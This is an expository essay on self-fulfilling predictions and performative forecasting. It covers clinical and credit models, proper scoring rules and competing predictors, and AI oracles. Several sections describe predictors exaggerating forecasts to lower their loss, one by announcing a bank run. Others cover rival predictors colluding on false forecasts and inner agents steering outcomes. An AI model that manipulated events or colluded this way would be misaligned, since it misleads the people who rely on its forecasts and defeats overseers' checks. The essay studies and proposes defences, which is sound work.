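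Suppose a predictor announces each day whether a user will go for a run that evening. At first it announces a run 40% of the time, in line with the user's habits. The user runs on 90% of the evenings when it announces a run and on 1% of the others. If its developers keep retraining it on fresh data, the share of runs settles at the value of *q* for which 0.9*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = *q*, about 9%. The user's evenings then match the announcements 98% of the time. If the user had ignored the predictor, random announcements at the original rates would have matched only 52% of the time.

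Nobody aimed at this result, but the user's compliance favours forecasts that work well as suggestions, and retraining makes those forecasts more common. Together they carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone. The result can also survive a disturbance. If a knee injury rules out running, the user and the predictor will probably settle on another routine, and the evenings will again match the forecasts. This comes closer to steering than anything in the petrol town, because it produces a regular life and not only accurate forecasts.

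The predictor contributes only part of that. If the user loses interest and goes back to doing as they please, the predictor relearns the old habits and returns to 40% rather than switching to more persuasive announcements. It also doesn't choose announcements for their accuracy, since it could be right on 99% of evenings by always announcing an evening in, but doesn't do this.

A more capable predictor might shorten the process. If its training data included many users who had slid into routines, it could forecast the eventual routine on the first morning. The drift would then happen largely inside its computation, and the records would show no gradual change. From outside, this would be hard to distinguish from an explicit search for a fixed point, although the predictor isn't running one and isn't guaranteed to find a fixed point.

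### Credit scores

For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high estimated risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that borrowers of a certain kind default with probability 0.04 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the bank's estimate. If the bank starts with an estimate of 8%, 8.8% of them default. Retraining raises the estimate to 8.8%, and about 9.3% then default. With further retraining, both the estimate and the default rate settle at 10%.

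Suppose a second group of borrowers is slightly worse off and defaults with probability 0.06 + 0.6*p*. At any given interest rate, the groups' default rates differ by two percentage points. After retraining, the bank's estimates for the two groups are 10% and 15%, which match their actual default rates. The feedback has multiplied the original difference by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

An auditor who checks the estimates against the outcomes will find them excellent. People normally investigate a faulty prediction after it fails, but a self-fulfilling one comes true, and the bank may rely on it more because of its good record. To measure the effect, the bank would have to offer some borrowers a rate that doesn't depend on their score. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it could also estimate the risk of default separately for each interest rate.

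That would not deal with applicants who change their behaviour to suit the score. Perdomo and colleagues simulate this with real credit records and a standard classifier. The simulated applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines, each in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it, but remain exactly as likely to default. In this case, the score's influence makes the old score less informative instead of making it come true.

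Sometimes a prediction changes the record of an event without changing the event. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and the police record 40 of them where they patrol heavily and 20 where they don't. Because of a software error, a model ranks the northern district as more dangerous, so the police patrol heavily there. That month's records show 40 offences in the north and 20 in the south. When the model is retrained on those records, it keeps the ranking, even if someone has fixed the error.

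### Clinical models that stay accurate while doing harm

Doctors may use predictions to reserve scarce or burdensome treatments for patients with a good prognosis. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that probably wouldn't help. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. It trains a model on past patients to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and then treats only those with the better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the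 patients it was helping.

A made-up example shows how this looks to someone monitoring the model. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the change, when everyone received radiotherapy, the AUC was about 0.60. Afterwards it is 0.70. The model is better at distinguishing survivors from patients who die because more patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

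An increase of that size is plausible. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harmful self-fulfilling policies appeared without extreme treatment effects. They used simulated data and a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Their work therefore shows that the problem can occur under ordinary-looking conditions, but not how often it does. They also found that a model's AUC can fall when the model helps patients, so a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a helpful model.

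A check of calibration, which compares forecast probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal the radiotherapy model's error, since it forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and remains calibrated once doctors act on it, then it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it left treatment unchanged, or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Any model that improves care must therefore lose its calibration for some patients.

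Retraining is the usual response to lost calibration, but here it makes things worse by removing the only warning sign. The new model forecasts a 30% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. This is still below the hospital's cut-off, so they remain untreated and 30% of them survive. The model has reached a fixed point where its forecasts are correct and the patients still go untreated.

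A predictor may keep making a self-fulfilling prediction even if medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hospital that uses a model to allocate ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer it to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, who might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may worsen because they don't get ECMO. If better machines later made the treatment worthwhile for them, the hospital's records would contain no cases showing this.

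*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests, as a partial remedy, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the petrol town, if the forecaster gives equal weight to the old records, with shortages in 40% of weeks, and to the latest ones, the forecast settles at about 0.47 instead of 0.6. This reduces the forecast's influence, but shortages now occur in about 53% of weeks, so the forecast stays too low.

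Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen carers have access to the model and the others don't. Researchers then compare how the two groups' patients fare. With the figures above, about 60% of patients would survive six months under carers without the model, and 50% under carers with it.

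## What would a predictor do if it took its influence into account?

The retrained forecaster in the petrol town settles at 0.6 because each update treats past shortages as given. Suppose that a consequence-aware predictor replaces it. This one knows the reaction function and publishes whichever forecast has the lowest expected squared error, counting the forecast's own effect on drivers. (Whether training would produce such a predictor is a separate question.) For any reaction function of the form *f*(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, the expected squared error is

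(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) = *p*² − 2*p* *f*(*p*) + *f*(*p*) = *a* + (*b* − 2*a*)*p* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*².

In the petrol town *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, so the last term is zero and the loss is 0.3 − 0.1*p*. The loss falls as the forecast rises, so the predictor publishes 1. Drivers panic, and the town runs short in 80% of weeks. The expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the fixed point.

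The exaggeration costs the predictor 0.04, but it cuts the variance of the event from 0.24 to 0.16.

The predictor favours shortages only when they lower its loss. When the second filling station opens and *a* falls to 0.1, the loss becomes 0.1 + 0.3*p*, which is lowest at a forecast of 0. Shortages then occur in 10% of weeks, and the loss is 0.10 instead of the 0.16 at the new fixed point of 0.2. If the predictor had kept publishing 1, shortages would have had a probability of 0.6 and been hard to predict again. Changing its forecast kept them predictable. Their predictability is a fact about the town, so this predictor meets the test for steering, which the retrained forecaster did not.

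The predictor exaggerates less when its influence is weaker. If *b* is positive but below 0.5, the best forecast is (1 − *b*)/(1 − 2*b*) times as far from one half as the fixed point, unless that would take it past 0 or 1. Once *b* reaches 0.5, no forecast beats the better of 0 and 1. If people react against the forecast, as with the traffic jam whose probability is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the predictor instead understates, publishing 0.575 rather than the correct 0.6. This makes the jam about 61% likely and slightly easier to predict.

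### Why honest forecasts lose

This problem is not specific to squared error. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider an expert, human or AI, who reports probabilities for a list of outcomes and tries to maximise an expected score. The expert knows the reaction function, but the person who sets the score doesn't. They call a report honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it, so the honest reports are the fixed points.

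Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. By a standard theorem, every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve *G*, where *G*(*q*) is the expected score for honestly reporting *q*. An expert who reports *p* when the true probability is *q* has an expected score equal to the height at *q* of the curve's tangent at *p*. A strictly convex curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so honesty gives the best expected score while *q* stays fixed. But the curve is highest at one of its ends, so an honest expert expects a higher score for some values of *q* than for others. An expert who can change *q* therefore has a reason to do so.

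Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, an incorrect forecast can score better than a correct one, even where the predictor's influence is too weak to create more than one fixed point. Their proof starts with a case where the event's probability always equals the published forecast, so every forecast is correct and some extreme one scores best. They then weaken the influence very slightly. For example, if publishing *p* makes the event's probability *f*(*p*) = 0.99*p* + 0.006, the only correct forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Publishing 1 makes the event 99.6% likely and reduces the expected error to 0.004.

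They also show that such cases are typical. If nature draws *f* at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no fixed point strictly inside the range of possible forecasts is optimal. For a single probability, the reason is visible in the condition for the best forecast, when that lies strictly between 0 and 1:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*).

The left side is the size of the misreport. It can be zero only if the reaction function or the curve *G* is flat at that forecast.

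With squared error, *G*′/*G*″ is *p* − ½, so the misreport is at most half the slope of the reaction function. The logarithmic score limits it to about 0.22 times the slope. This score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 1 that fails, so the petrol predictor would publish about 0.82, and shortages would then be 71% likely. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar upper bound, proportional to the forecast's influence.

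A toy simulation generated 1,000 random linear reactions over five outcomes and computed the best forecast under squared error for the 948 runs that finished in time. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared differences), and errors above five or ten percentage points were common. Stronger influence tended to produce larger errors, but the correlation was only about 0.31, and how lopsided the fixed point was mattered more. The simulation did not measure how strongly real forecasts affect real events.

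### Designing a better score

One remedy, given the condition above, is to choose a curve for which *G*′/*G*″ is tiny. With the exponential *G*′(*p*) = e<sup>*Kp*</sup>, the ratio is 1/*K* everywhere, so a large enough *K* makes the misreport arbitrarily small. With *K* = 50, the petrol predictor publishes 0.62 and shortages are 61% likely.

But this rule penalizes a given misreport over 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Between one quarter and three quarters, the factor is about 70 billion. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that one can't sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI trained on such a score might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect.

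With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee. The expert can then misreport along a contour of *G*, on which all honest reports earn the same score, and lose little by doing so. If the world reacts by moving towards outcomes that are easier to predict, the expert scores higher than it would have by reporting honestly. Some error roughly proportional to the forecast's influence is unavoidable.

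Another approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the part of the error that measures how wrong the forecast is. The town could have the predictor repeat a forecast *p* for *n* weeks, record the share *s* of weeks with a shortage, and charge it

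(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

On average this equals (*p* − *f*(*p*))². The average penalty is now 0.04 for a forecast of 1 and zero for a forecast of 0.6, so the predictor no longer has a reason to exaggerate. The formula gives the right incentive with as few as two weeks, although individual penalties are then very noisy. The town has to be able to repeat the forecast under the same conditions, which a founder asking about her one startup can't do. Where several forecasts are correct, they all have an average penalty of zero, so the score doesn't determine which one the predictor chooses.

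*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) takes a third approach, for yes-or-no events. It presents a model that includes audits, and a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in that model.

### Are predictable worlds bad worlds?

A town with fewer petrol shortages is more predictable than one that runs short half the time, and also nicer to live in. So why worry? One of the examples from Oesterheld and colleagues is less comforting. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

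*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is none of these. It is 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has a loss of 0.054. The best that the predictor can do while keeping the bank reasonably safe is to publish about 0.03, with a loss of 0.078. It therefore announces a certain run and probably ruins the bank, although nothing in its score concerns banks.

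Hudson and Treutlein go much further, arguing that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. Getting from the bank example to this conclusion requires some large assumptions.

The predictor could steer events only as far as its forecasts affect them. In the petrol town, no forecast can push the probability of a shortage below 0.3 or above 0.8, however clever the predictor is. An oracle that writes long answers for people who trust it has many more ways to affect events than one that publishes a number about petrol. Readers would also have to respond in a way that makes the forecast come true. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that a self-fulfilling forecast will tend to look good to its audience, because people who hear that they are about to do something and regret it can decide not to. This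 protection fails in a bank run, where each depositor is right to withdraw if the others are going to, so a forecast that nobody likes can still come true.

The predictor's planning horizon matters just as much. If it counts only the score on the present question, it has a reason to make that answer certain but no reason to make the rest of the world predictable. Settling one question may take only a very small intervention. A predictor that counts its total score over all future questions would try to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximises total accuracy, or fewer questions if it minimises total error. The petrol predictor loses 0.20 points each week even with its best forecast, so it could avoid losing about 10 points over a year if the town stopped asking.

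In an intermediate case, a predictor's objective covers the accuracy of each forecast until the outcome is known. The predictor could then use later forecasts to make earlier ones come true. It would have no chance to do this when trained on ordinary historical data, so, as Hudson and Treutlein note, it would score just as well in training as a predictor whose objective covered accuracy only at the moment of forecasting.

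The catastrophic version of the worry seems to me to require a predictor with both great reach and a long horizon. The bank example requires only that people trust the forecast and that the predictor minimises its expected error on one question.

### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes removing the incentive by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Its motivating example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. As with the school that helps struggling students, no single forecast is correct. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.13. That forecast is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die. A forecast slightly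 above 70% would save most of them, but its expected squared error would be about 0.41.

The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower risk. If the forecasts affect patients only through the choice of treatment, neither one changes the risk it describes. But the unit can check only the forecast for the treatment it gives. An honest predictor reports a risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the patients get extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports 95% with extra care, the patients don't get it, the forecast of 90% is correct, and the expected squared error falls to 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable with one predictor if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best and the score treats all outcomes alike.

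Under Hudson's scheme, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, for the option the unit chose. With two predictors and squared error, the first one receives

(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²,

where *q* is the true risk under that option. The variance *q*(1 − *q*) appears in both scores and cancels, so neither predictor gains from a more predictable patient. Hudson pairs this with a decision rule that takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. If one predictor claims a 95% risk with extra care while its rival reports 20%, the patients get the care and the liar loses 0.56 on average.

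A set of forecasts is an equilibrium if no predictor can gain by changing its own. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would most prefer if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Such incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

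The cancellation also works in the petrol town if drivers respond to the average of two published forecasts. Suppose both predictors publish 0.6 and one of them switches to 1. The average rises to 0.8 and the chance of a shortage to 0.7. The predictor that switched is now off by 0.3 and its rival by 0.1, so it loses 0.08. A lone predictor would have gained 0.04 from the same switch.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately let each model learn from its influence on the decision. Models without a rival became very accurate about the action taken, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the decision-maker levelled off. Models that competed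 against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, most quickly when the two forecasts differed slightly. These results support the mechanism, but Hudson has not yet tested it on real data or in a more complex environment.

The list of options also has to cover every way a forecast can affect the outcome. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit hasn't specified what to order there, and the forecast might influence that. In the intensive care unit, a patient might hear the forecast and lose hope, which would also affect the outcome.

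### Collusion, shared errors and unequal knowledge

Two predictors have no reason to collude, because their scores always add up to zero and so no joint lie can benefit both. Coordination among some, but not all, of the predictors may even help. When the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, a single honest predictor may be unable to correct the others. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, shows that predictors are honest about the chosen option again if groups can change their forecasts together, because all the predictors but one can jointly expose the remaining one's lie and gain from it.

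Collusion for some other purpose is harder to rule out. Two predictors that publish identical forecasts both score zero, whether the forecasts are honest or not. If both would benefit from a particular decision, they can publish the same false forecast without lowering their scores. Either could still gain by switching to an honest forecast. The equilibrium argument relies on this, but it assumes that a predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed. Hudson's training procedure enforces that assumption when it computes the updates. A capable model competing with its own copy might instead reason that the copy will do whatever it does, in which case honesty would no longer improve its score.

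Two predictors can make the same error without coordinating. Suppose both believe that the extra care raises the risk of death to 95%. The unit withholds it, 90% of the patients die as forecast, and both predictors score zero with an excellent record. Either predictor would gain by discovering the mistake, but two models trained on the same misleading records may both miss it. Giving the care to some patients at random would reveal the error. But Hudson's version of random choice covers only options that look acceptable, and the extra care might not look acceptable after these forecasts.

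The theorems also assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a predictor can gain by misreporting when its rival is mistaken. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 85%. Both predictors know the figure for B, but only the first knows the figure for A, which its rival puts at 10%. If both report what they believe, the doctors choose B and both predictors score zero. If the first predictor instead reports 86% for A, the doctors choose A. Its forecast is then off by 0.36 and its rival's by 0.40, so it finishes 0.03 ahead when the errors are squared, and many patients get the worse treatment.

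Averaging the forecasts doesn't help. The first predictor can report 76% for A and 0% for B, which gives averages of 43% and 42.5%. The doctors again choose A, and nobody checks the forecast for B. In this example, the scheme leads the predictor to favor questions on which its rival is ignorant, rather than predictable outcomes.

Hudson leaves the problem of unequal information to future work and considers it less of a concern when both predictors are parts of the same model. That is probably right, but two parts of one model are also the most likely to share errors and anticipate each other's lies.

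## Can a predictor with no concept of itself still give self-fulfilling answers?

The predictor that exaggerated petrol shortages had to model how its own forecasts affected drivers. Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a predictor that could never learn that its forecasts have such effects, because it does not represent itself in its model of the world. It would learn by filling in gaps in a huge collection of data, such as everything on the internet. Its world model would give no special status to the system, any part of it or anything it causes.

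The predictor's model could still contain facts about the machine it runs on. If that machine is a supercomputer in Mexico, the predictor may learn from news stories that an AI project uses it. But it wouldn't conclude that the project is "me", because nothing in its model represents the predictor itself. A system trained by reward, by contrast, has to represent its own actions to learn which ones lead to reward.

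Byrnes's predictor has no representation of anyone asking it questions, so its operators would write ordinary software to search the world model. To find a cancer treatment, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines a certain immune therapy with a certain blood therapy, and the operators could then try that combination.

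Byrnes argued that a system can't manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself if it doesn't know it is a computation running somewhere in the world. He still expected some misleading answers. For example, the system might describe a scenario in which cancer disappears without mentioning that a plague has killed everybody. The operators could guard against this by rejecting very improbable scenarios and by asking what a treatment would do to life expectancy.

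Byrnes had presented Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses for prediction, as clearly self-unaware. He later corrected this, because the method predicts by running the programs it has selected, and it is less obvious whether those programs are self-unaware. It is also unclear whether trained neural networks are self-unaware, since engineers understand the training algorithm much better than the network it produces. One reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody had any idea how to build one.

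Byrnes gave up on the strict separation. Sixteen days later, his *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) called the separation "entirely unnecessary" and suggested it might make the predictor worse, because information about how a system formed its beliefs is useful to it. Instead, he relied on fixing the training data in advance and asking only about worlds without advanced AI.

### Meeting itself as a stranger

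John Maxwell described a similar predictor in 2019, but did not try to hide anything from it. He expected machine-learning systems to be "dualists" by default, meaning that they would treat data about themselves like any other data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disputed that training would have this result. Maxwell's predictor models most of the world coarsely and models whatever matters for the question in more detail. Eventually it finds that one important object is a machine that publishes forecasts, and it studies this machine as it would any other object, such as a volcano.

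At first, Maxwell didn't expect a predictor with no concept of itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. He contrasted it with a famous stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued, realises that the column will make the price fall, and looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. The analyst has to feed the draft back into the forecast, which a predictor that only turns data into forecasts doesn't do. But Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes several ways in which such a predictor can end up doing this.

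### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

Suppose all the predictor has learned about the machine that publishes the petrol forecasts is that its forecasts always come true. When the predictor's operators ask how next year will go, it drafts a story of the year and revises it until the parts are consistent. In the first draft, the town runs short of petrol in 40% of weeks and the machine forecasts 0.4. Drivers would react to that forecast by causing shortages in 50% of weeks. Since the machine is always right, the predictor changes the forecast to 0.5, then revises the drivers' reaction, and so on. The story stops changing when the forecast and the shortage rate are both 0.6. If the operators publish that number, it will be correct.

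Retraining produced the same sequence over several years, but here it happens within one computation. One of Byrnes's readers had pointed out that storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" doesn't make a system choose its outputs for their effects. To choose them that way, it needs a variable for its output, which it can set to different values, and a criterion for comparing the results. In the petrol story, the criterion is plausibility and the variable is the other machine's forecast, which the predictor never has to recognise as its own answer.

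A search can also favour self-fulfilling forecasts without revising anything. Beam search extends many candidate stories at once and discards the least plausible. Suppose the forecaster in the stories can only announce "shortage" or "no shortage", and each announcement appears in half of the stories. If we treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0, "shortage" comes true 80% of the time and "no shortage" 70%. If the search discards every story in which the forecaster is wrong, about 53% of the remaining stories contain the "shortage" announcement. The shift is small because drivers react only moderately. If announcing "shortage" always caused one, while "no shortage" came true half the time, two thirds of the remaining stories would contain the "shortage" announcement.

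Maxwell came to doubt that revising a story would always lead to a fixed point, since a change that makes one part more plausible may make another part less so. He still expected any good search to tend towards a fixed point, because self-consistent stories are among the most plausible.

The predictor also has to treat the forecaster as infallible about events that forecasts can affect. A perfect record of predicting eclipses is no evidence of that, though a crude model might not distinguish the two cases. And the search has to change the forecast after working out its consequences. A system that writes strictly in order, sampling each word from its probability given the earlier words, doesn't do this unless it also learns to plan ahead or revise drafts.

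### Mistaking an effect for evidence

Byrnes describes another route to self-fulfilling answers in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019). Engineers ask a predictor to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is …". They then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. The predictor learns that a sentence naming a material comes before articles about that material, and it can learn this without any idea that it wrote the sentence.

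Suppose the predictor considers "pyrite" 60% likely to be the next word and "hematite" 40%. Articles about pyrite are confusing, so even the most likely one has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, while the most likely article about hematite has a probability of 1 in 100. If the predictor looks for the most probable combination of word and article, pyrite scores 0.0006 and hematite 0.004, so its expectations about the article lead it to answer "hematite".

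This is a mistake, because some article about pyrite is certain to follow the word "pyrite". The probabilities of the possible articles therefore add up to 1, and the word should keep its 60%. Byrnes describes the error more generally. A system that thinks *X* likely and *Y* unlikely, then learns that *X* causes *Y*, should raise its estimate of *Y*, but it may lower its estimate of *X* instead. People often make this error, and he saw no way to guarantee that a machine never would.

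One reply suggested drawing a word at random according to its probability, as language models commonly do, instead of searching for the best whole sequence. With the figures above, the answer would be pyrite 60% of the time, which seems to deal with this example. But Byrnes's original query has the same weakness. The "least improbable scenario" is the single most probable whole story, so the query tends to favour a cure whose discovery involves few surprising details.

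Fixing the training data in advance would stop the predictor from learning about the articles by experience. It could still infer from general knowledge that people tend to feed articles to systems like the one described in its data. Byrnes worried most about this part of the problem.

### The box on the desk

A crude model of the predictor can also become true because the predictor uses it. In a reply to Maxwell, a reader imagined a predictor whose world model includes a metal box on the desk that always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy leading to the most paperclips. The predictor is that box, but its world model doesn't include this fact. The box's owner asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century.

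The answer depends on how carefully the owner protects the records, which depends on what the box announces, so the predictor has to predict the box's output. Suppose that both 10% and 90% would come true if announced. An owner who hears 10% will keep more on paper and need more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will output 10%. Given that output, the records have a 10% chance. The predictor gives this as its honest answer, which makes its prediction about the box correct.

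The predictor passes the test for steering, even though it has no goal involving paperclips and never had to simulate itself in detail. Its answer would change to 90% if the owner started to celebrate good news by printing and clipping certificates, and this used more paperclips than the paper archive does.

Most false beliefs about the box would not survive in this way. Suppose the predictor in the petrol town believes the box always publishes 0.9. It calculates that drivers will then cause shortages in 75% of weeks, and publishes 0.75. When it next checks the records, it finds that its belief was wrong. The paperclip belief survives because the forecast it picks out always comes true. It makes a difference only where at least two forecasts would come true, and in the petrol town only 0.6 would.

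The predictor must also get the belief from somewhere. Byrnes considered an oracle that wrongly models itself as manipulative and called this "a bizarrely specific modeling error that came out of nowhere". That seems a fair description of a belief about paperclips, but a belief about being manipulative could come from the many texts online about manipulative AI systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured whether such descriptions affect the models that learn from them. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then gave them scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. This rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text was extra documents about misaligned AIs in similar scenarios, and fell to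 9% when the extra documents were about well-behaved AIs instead.

On questions about topics that the extra documents didn't cover, documents about misaligned AI made no difference, while those about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. After further training in following instructions and choosing preferred answers, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one. So AI systems can come to behave like the AI described in their training documents, but the harmful effect was small and did not last. The models in the experiment were also told that they were AI assistants, whereas Maxwell's predictor is not told that it is the box.

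### A predictor that simulates itself

If the predictor rejects a coarse model of the box as inadequate, it may try to simulate the box in detail. The simulated machine has to answer the same question, so it starts its own simulation, and so on with no natural end. A program with exact information about its computing power would probably use it all up and crash.

Maxwell considers what would happen if the predictor underestimated its own power. It would simulate a slightly weaker machine, which would simulate an even weaker one, and so on until the weakest crashed. The machine directly above the crashed one would forecast the petrol town as if no forecast existed, and get 0.4. Each machine above that would forecast the reaction to the answer from the machine below it, so the answers would approach 0.6, as they did under retraining.

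With other reaction functions, the result depends on arbitrary implementation details. For the box that flashes green with probability 1 − *p*, the forecasts alternate, so the final answer depends on whether the number of levels is even or odd. Where several forecasts are correct, the assumption about the crashed machine at the lowest level can determine which one is given. This route requires detailed knowledge of the predictor's own workings and a rather specific mistake about its resources, so in this form it seems less likely than the others.

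Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect and requires much less. Each time, the predictor sees its previous forecast in the news and predicts the reaction to it. The operators may keep asking until the answer stops changing. A capable predictor might foresee this and give the final answer at once. Maxwell notes that a sufficiently detailed forecast would then describe the whole process, so people might see where it was heading and avoid an unwanted outcome.

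### Making the regress well defined

Mathematicians can remove the regress by asking for a consistent set of answers instead of a chain of simulations. A *reflective oracle* (unrelated to AI oracles) is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *q*?" The program may itself consult the device. For a program that always finishes, the device must answer yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

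Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the device always says yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the device says yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the device is allowed to answer randomly. Random answers make consistency possible despite the abrupt change at one half, as the coin toss did for the school that helps students below a cut-off.

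Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program will output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle is right whether it always says yes or always says no. Reflective oracles therefore guarantee that a consistent self-prediction exists, but they don't determine which one the predictor will make. No real computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly.

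In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to make AIXI part of the world it models. Their agent considers whole universes that include itself and predicts its own actions along with everything else, whereas ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given. Like Maxwell's predictor, the agent starts out uncertain about what it is and learns this from evidence.

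The predictor's forecasts are guaranteed to converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the universe it lives in, a condition called a "grain of truth". Ordinary AIXI fails this condition in any universe that contains it, because AIXI is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, which use reflective oracles, satisfy it, so agents that predict one another can all be right.

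The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study also treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. A predictor that reasoned this way could treat its own answer as evidence of what similar predictors will say, even if nobody reads it. But these agents choose actions for reward, using idealised computations. The work shows that a predictor can model itself consistently as part of the world, but does not establish whether real predictors would do so.

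### Agents inside the prediction

The search for a self-fulfilling answer can come from something the predictor represents, as well as from the predictor itself. Solomonoff induction considers every program, and some programs are agents with goals. Such an agent could forecast accurately for years, keep its weight among the predictor's hypotheses, and then use one forecast to bring about something it wants.

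Suppose the agent gives an event a 99% chance and a rival hypothesis gives it 50%. If the predictor publishes the agent's forecast and the event happens, the agent's weight relative to its rival nearly doubles. If the event doesn't happen, its relative weight falls to a fiftieth of what it was, but the forecast may already have done harm. A self-fulfilling forecast therefore gives the agent more influence over the next forecast. This requires the predictor to consider hypotheses rich enough to include a planner that models the predictor and its readers, but the predictor needs no concept of itself.

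*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses how such an agent might influence a predictor. A predictor that considers every process that might have produced its data, as Solomonoff induction does, could suspect that the data come from a simulation run by a future AI to influence its answers. A predictor that models one specific physical process, such as the way its developers collected web pages, would not suspect this. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how to ensure that training produces the second kind of predictor.

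They worry more about a simpler case, in which the text to be predicted comes from another AI. In 1990, the best guess at who had played an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been a human grandmaster, but by 2022 it was a computer. A predictor continuing a brilliant research paper may similarly infer that an AI wrote it, and then write what that AI would write. If the AI it imagines is manipulative, the text will be manipulative too. The predictor doesn't have to be very clever for this to matter, because even a human researcher doing their best impression of a hostile superintelligence could give bad advice.

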